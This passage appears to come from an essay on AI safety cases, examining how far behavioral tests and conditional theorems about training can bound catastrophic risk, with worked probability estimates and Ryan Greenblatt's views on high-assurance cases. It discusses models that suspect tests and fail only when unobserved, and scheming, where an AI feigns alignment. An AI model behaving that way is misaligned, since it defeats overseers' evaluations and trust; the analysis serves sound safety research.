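The 3/*n* formula requires trials that resemble real use. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it would in real use, but a developer can't simply assume that it does. Suppose a developer ran 30,000 trials without a failure but counted only the 4% in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. That would leave 1,200 trials and raise the upper limit on the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 400. Even this limit could be too optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without showing it.

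Theorems about training are attractive here because they don't depend on fooling the model. But if such a theorem's assumptions are false, and the resulting failures occur only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, the bottom row of the table above applies. More behavioral tests won't help in that case, but checks on the training run would, such as comparing kernels at different points in training, because a model has much less opportunity to influence them.

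A model's limited capabilities can partly make up for weak evidence about its alignment. If *r* in the formula is the rate of catastrophic harm, limited capabilities keep it low, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan won't do much damage even if the arguments about its alignment are wrong. This protection shrinks as models become more capable. If *r* becomes 100 times higher and the doubt in *A* stays the same, the estimated risk becomes almost 100 times higher.

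No developer appears to have published a risk report that relies on a theorem about training. This fits AISI's observation in 2024 that most frontier developers did not use such proofs. So far, no theorem seems to have changed a judgment about a frontier model's safety.

### Whether a theorem could close the gap

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases if progress is fast. Greenblatt uses the term for a thorough, auditable argument that the total existential risk from a company's AI is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company builds and uses an AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, Greenblatt thinks the chance that the company makes such a case is below 20%.

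One obstacle is security, because the company would have to protect the model from the most capable state hackers. The other is scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own goals. Greenblatt thinks even unusually favorable evidence might only lower the chance of scheming to about 3%. Getting from there to 0.25% would require further evidence that is about 13 times as likely to appear if the AI is safe as if it isn't. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that breakthroughs will provide new, independent evidence of this strength in so short a time.

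Greenblatt also expects companies to continue without a high-assurance safety case, because they would lose their place at the frontier if they paused for long. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company might be right to continue if it could use its AI to reduce the risks from others. Greenblatt therefore prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests that can only contribute to a safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should itself collect evidence about risks throughout development, so they see Greenblatt's complaint as similar to their own criticism of AI safety cases.

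A conditional theorem could in principle supply the missing evidence. Suppose a theorem shows that a training method cannot produce a schemer if *A* holds, and the developer is 92% confident in *A*. If the chance of scheming is still 3% when *A* is false, the overall chance falls to 8% of 3%, or about 0.24%. That would barely meet Greenblatt's threshold, considering scheming alone.

But this assumes that scheming is no more likely when *A* is false than it was on the earlier evidence. Suppose instead that training produces schemers only when it changes a model's internal representations in unexpected ways, and that these are exactly the cases where *A* fails. Then the entire 3% chance of scheming comes from the 8% of cases that the theorem doesn't cover. The chance of scheming in those cases is 37.5%, and the overall chance is still 3%. This is a realistic worry for a theorem that assumes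 fixed features, because a model would acquire unintended goals through feature learning. A developer who wants to count such a theorem as evidence of safety would have to show that its assumptions hold for the kinds of training most likely to produce a schemer.
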